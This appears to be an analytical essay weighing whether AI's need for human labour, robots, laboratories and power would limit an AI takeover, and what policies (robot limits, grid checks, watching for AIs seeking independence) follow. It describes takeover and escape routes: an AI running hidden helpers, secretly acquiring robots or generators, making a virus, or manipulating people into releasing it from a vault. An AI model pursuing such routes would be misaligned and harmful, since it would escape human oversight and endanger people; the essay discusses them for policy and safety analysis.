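On the website for their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to doubt that needing people would stop an AI. Crime bosses have run their organisations from prison without meeting most of the people who worked for them. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back, though it had never met them or tried to win their loyalty. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI companies to put AIs in charge of robots voluntarily, so an AI wouldn't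 need a secret factory.

The GPT-4o case shows that Lee underestimated how attached people can get to an AI, but asking a company to bring back a chatbot is very different from helping an AI build weapons. His argument about secret armies still seems right. It's much weaker for robots that people have built on purpose, because permits, deliveries and recruitment would all look normal. Lee more or less agreed when he told a reader that people who put AI in charge of everything would be in trouble if it turned against them.

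Yudkowsky and Soares also think AI could do without robots by using a biology laboratory to make tiny machines. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that even a very fast thinker sometimes has to wait for results. But they expect it to find quicker tests, run many at once, or build something that works whichever theory is true. For example, instead of ordering many drugs one by one, it might order a single bacterium that could make them all.

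The Human Genome Project was supposed to take 15 years and took 13. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years with better methods and equipment. Better methods can greatly speed up an experiment, but the researchers had to develop the better equipment first. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than people and that physical tests wouldn't slow it down much. Even instant thinking can't shorten the physical steps, so their prediction depends on the AI needing far fewer or far quicker tests, and nobody knows how much of that is possible.

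A dangerous virus would be much easier to make than a new industry. An AI that didn't care about surviving would need only the virus, while one that wanted to outlive people would also need its laboratory to produce machines that could run power stations and make chips, or that could replace the power stations and chips.

### What each view means for policy

Lee concludes that governments should keep AI out of weapons and key infrastructure rather than try to stop anyone from creating a hostile AI. One of his readers objected that this would sacrifice much of the economic benefit of robots, and that making AI share human goals would be cheaper if it worked. The benefit could be large. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson look forward to machines doing repetitive and dangerous jobs, so that production no longer depends on how many people are willing to do them. But people have power over an AI that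 needs them because they can refuse to work.

Other readers suggested ways to keep AI dependent on people. One would ban robots as dexterous as people. Another would allow repair robots only if someone on site controlled them, with at most ten robots per operator. If 12 million robots worked 20 hours a day, they would need about three million operators on eight-hour shifts, so the number of people AI needed could never fall to a thousand. The first reader replied that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, but they can see how skilful its hands are. Both rules would have to apply worldwide, and companies or countries that broke them could make a lot of money.

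Large AI sites also give governments something to regulate. According to *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, data centres and power supplies are slower to build than software and harder to move or hide. Governments could require safety checks before connecting a new site to the grid, or limit how fast sites grow. These measures would work well if dangerous AI needed gigawatts of power, but would hardly help if Byrnes is right that a single gaming chip could run a human-level AI.

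Cotra thinks governments and companies should take precautions before AI becomes self-sufficient, because an AI could seize power earlier. She suggests watching for AI systems that try to become less dependent on people, since a model planning a takeover would probably need to. A model secretly buying robots or generators would be a clear warning, but most people would see it as ordinary business if a company openly let its AI manage a robot factory, even though that would be a bigger step towards self-sufficiency.

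Yudkowsky and Soares think physical limits offer little safety, and they want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* reports their argument that even an AI in a vault with no network connection would manipulate people into letting it out. The AI could do this only if people read its answers, but anyone who spent $47 billion on a data centre would read at least some of them.

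Slow physical growth gives people time to respond to an AI that needs millions of robots before it can do without human help, though perhaps less time than they expect. If the number of robots doubles every year, then three years before there are enough, there will be only an eighth as many as the AI needs, and the danger will still look distant. A government that waited until there were half as many as needed would have one year left to pass and enforce a law. By then, factories and power companies would also rely on the robots, so switching them off would be expensive even if everybody agreed it was necessary.
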